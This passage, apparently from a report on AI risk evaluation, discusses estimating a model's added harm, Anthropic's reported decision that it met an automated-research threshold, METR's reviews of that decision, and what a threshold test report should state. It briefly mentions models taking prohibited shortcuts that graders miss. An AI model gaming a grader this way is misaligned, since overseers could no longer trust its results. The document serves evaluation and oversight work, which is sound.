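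To estimate the harm a model adds, a developer has to subtract the harm attackers could do without it. If attackers' existing tools succeed against 4% of targets, the model accounts for one of the five break-ins. At $1 million of damage each, that is $1 million of added harm instead of $5 million. Active Site's control group served the same purpose, since without it a reader might have credited AI with all four successes in the AI group.

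Someone attempting a biological attack would probably get far fewer tries than in this example, and each would take weeks and give others more chances to notice. Repetition would therefore help less, but a single success could be so harmful that even a small change in its probability would matter.

### Anthropic's decision on expected progress

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. It did not base this conclusion on any model passing a test. Under its policy, the threshold is met if either models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automating AI research dramatically accelerates AI progress.

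The policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has sustained without much help from AI. If a normal year brought a nine-fold gain from computing power and better algorithms combined, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. The rule applies if Anthropic either observes or expects such a doubling, so the company does not have to wait for results.

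*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market launch. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A version from 2 November added that this had happened before, and said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

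One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card assesses one model and the prospectus describes where the company's research is heading.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, where the threshold is 2. The difference is almost certainly smaller than the estimate's uncertainty, and most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold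 by then.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Drawing on that report, Cotra concluded on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

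A benchmark trend can show faster progress only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waited for a clear trend would act too late. Relying on expectations solves this problem. A similar rule for the other thresholds would let a developer prepare safeguards when component scores and partial progress suggested that the next model would succeed.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check the decision. In the prospectus, Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. Forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not discuss, so readers can't compare them with later results as they could with a published benchmark prediction.

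The practical consequences are also unclear, and Anthropic says it is still evaluating them. For AI research, the company plans under its policy to keep comprehensive records of AI development, pursue ambitious security projects and test its models' behaviour more systematically. The policy also requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The company says the threshold was met through expected progress and not by Mythos 5.2, so the review requirement may not yet apply to any released model.

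### What a test report should state

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to describe the evaluations of each model, their results and the reasoning about each threshold. It also asks outside reviewers to judge whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks. Its list of required contents does not mention such details as the number of attempts or the computing budget, although these can reverse a conclusion. For a threshold decision, a report should state:

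- **The decision.** It should quote the threshold and say whether the result is meant to rule the capability in or out. It should name the kind of attacker or user concerned and what that person could achieve without the model. The developer should also record, before testing begins, which results would change its decision, as Active Site did with its main measure.
- **The part of the task tested.** If the test covers only one skill, the report should explain why every realistic route requires that skill, and which alternatives the testers considered.
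- **The elicitation.** This includes the model version, scaffold, tools, token budget and any safeguards that the testers removed. Scores at several budgets would show whether performance was still rising when the test ended. Refusals need a separate count, because a model that declines to try has not shown that it would fail.
- **The attempts and the targets.** Readers need both numbers, since 12 successes on one network are not evidence about 12 networks. After a run of failures, the report should give the highest success rate that the results can't exclude, and say how far the failed attempts got.
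- **Help from people.** The report should say whether anyone steered the model, and whether a person with the relevant skills could have got it past the point where it failed.
- **Differences from real conditions.** For each one, such as absent defenders or a misconfigured router, the testers should say whether it probably raised or lowered the score, and whether anyone has measured by how much.
- **The grading.** Someone should have checked a sample of both successes and failures for prohibited shortcuts, weak tests and correct work that the grader rejected.
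- **The estimate of harm.** A success rate per attempt should come with assumptions about the number of targets, the cost of each attempt and the chance that someone stops the attacker, so that readers can replace them with their own.
- **The date and the missing evidence.** The report should say when the result will be too old to rely on, and which new model, scaffold or defence would require a new test. If the decision rests on a forecast, it should give the forecast as a range with a date, and if the developer has withheld the evidence for it, an outside reviewer who has seen that evidence should say whether it supports the conclusion.
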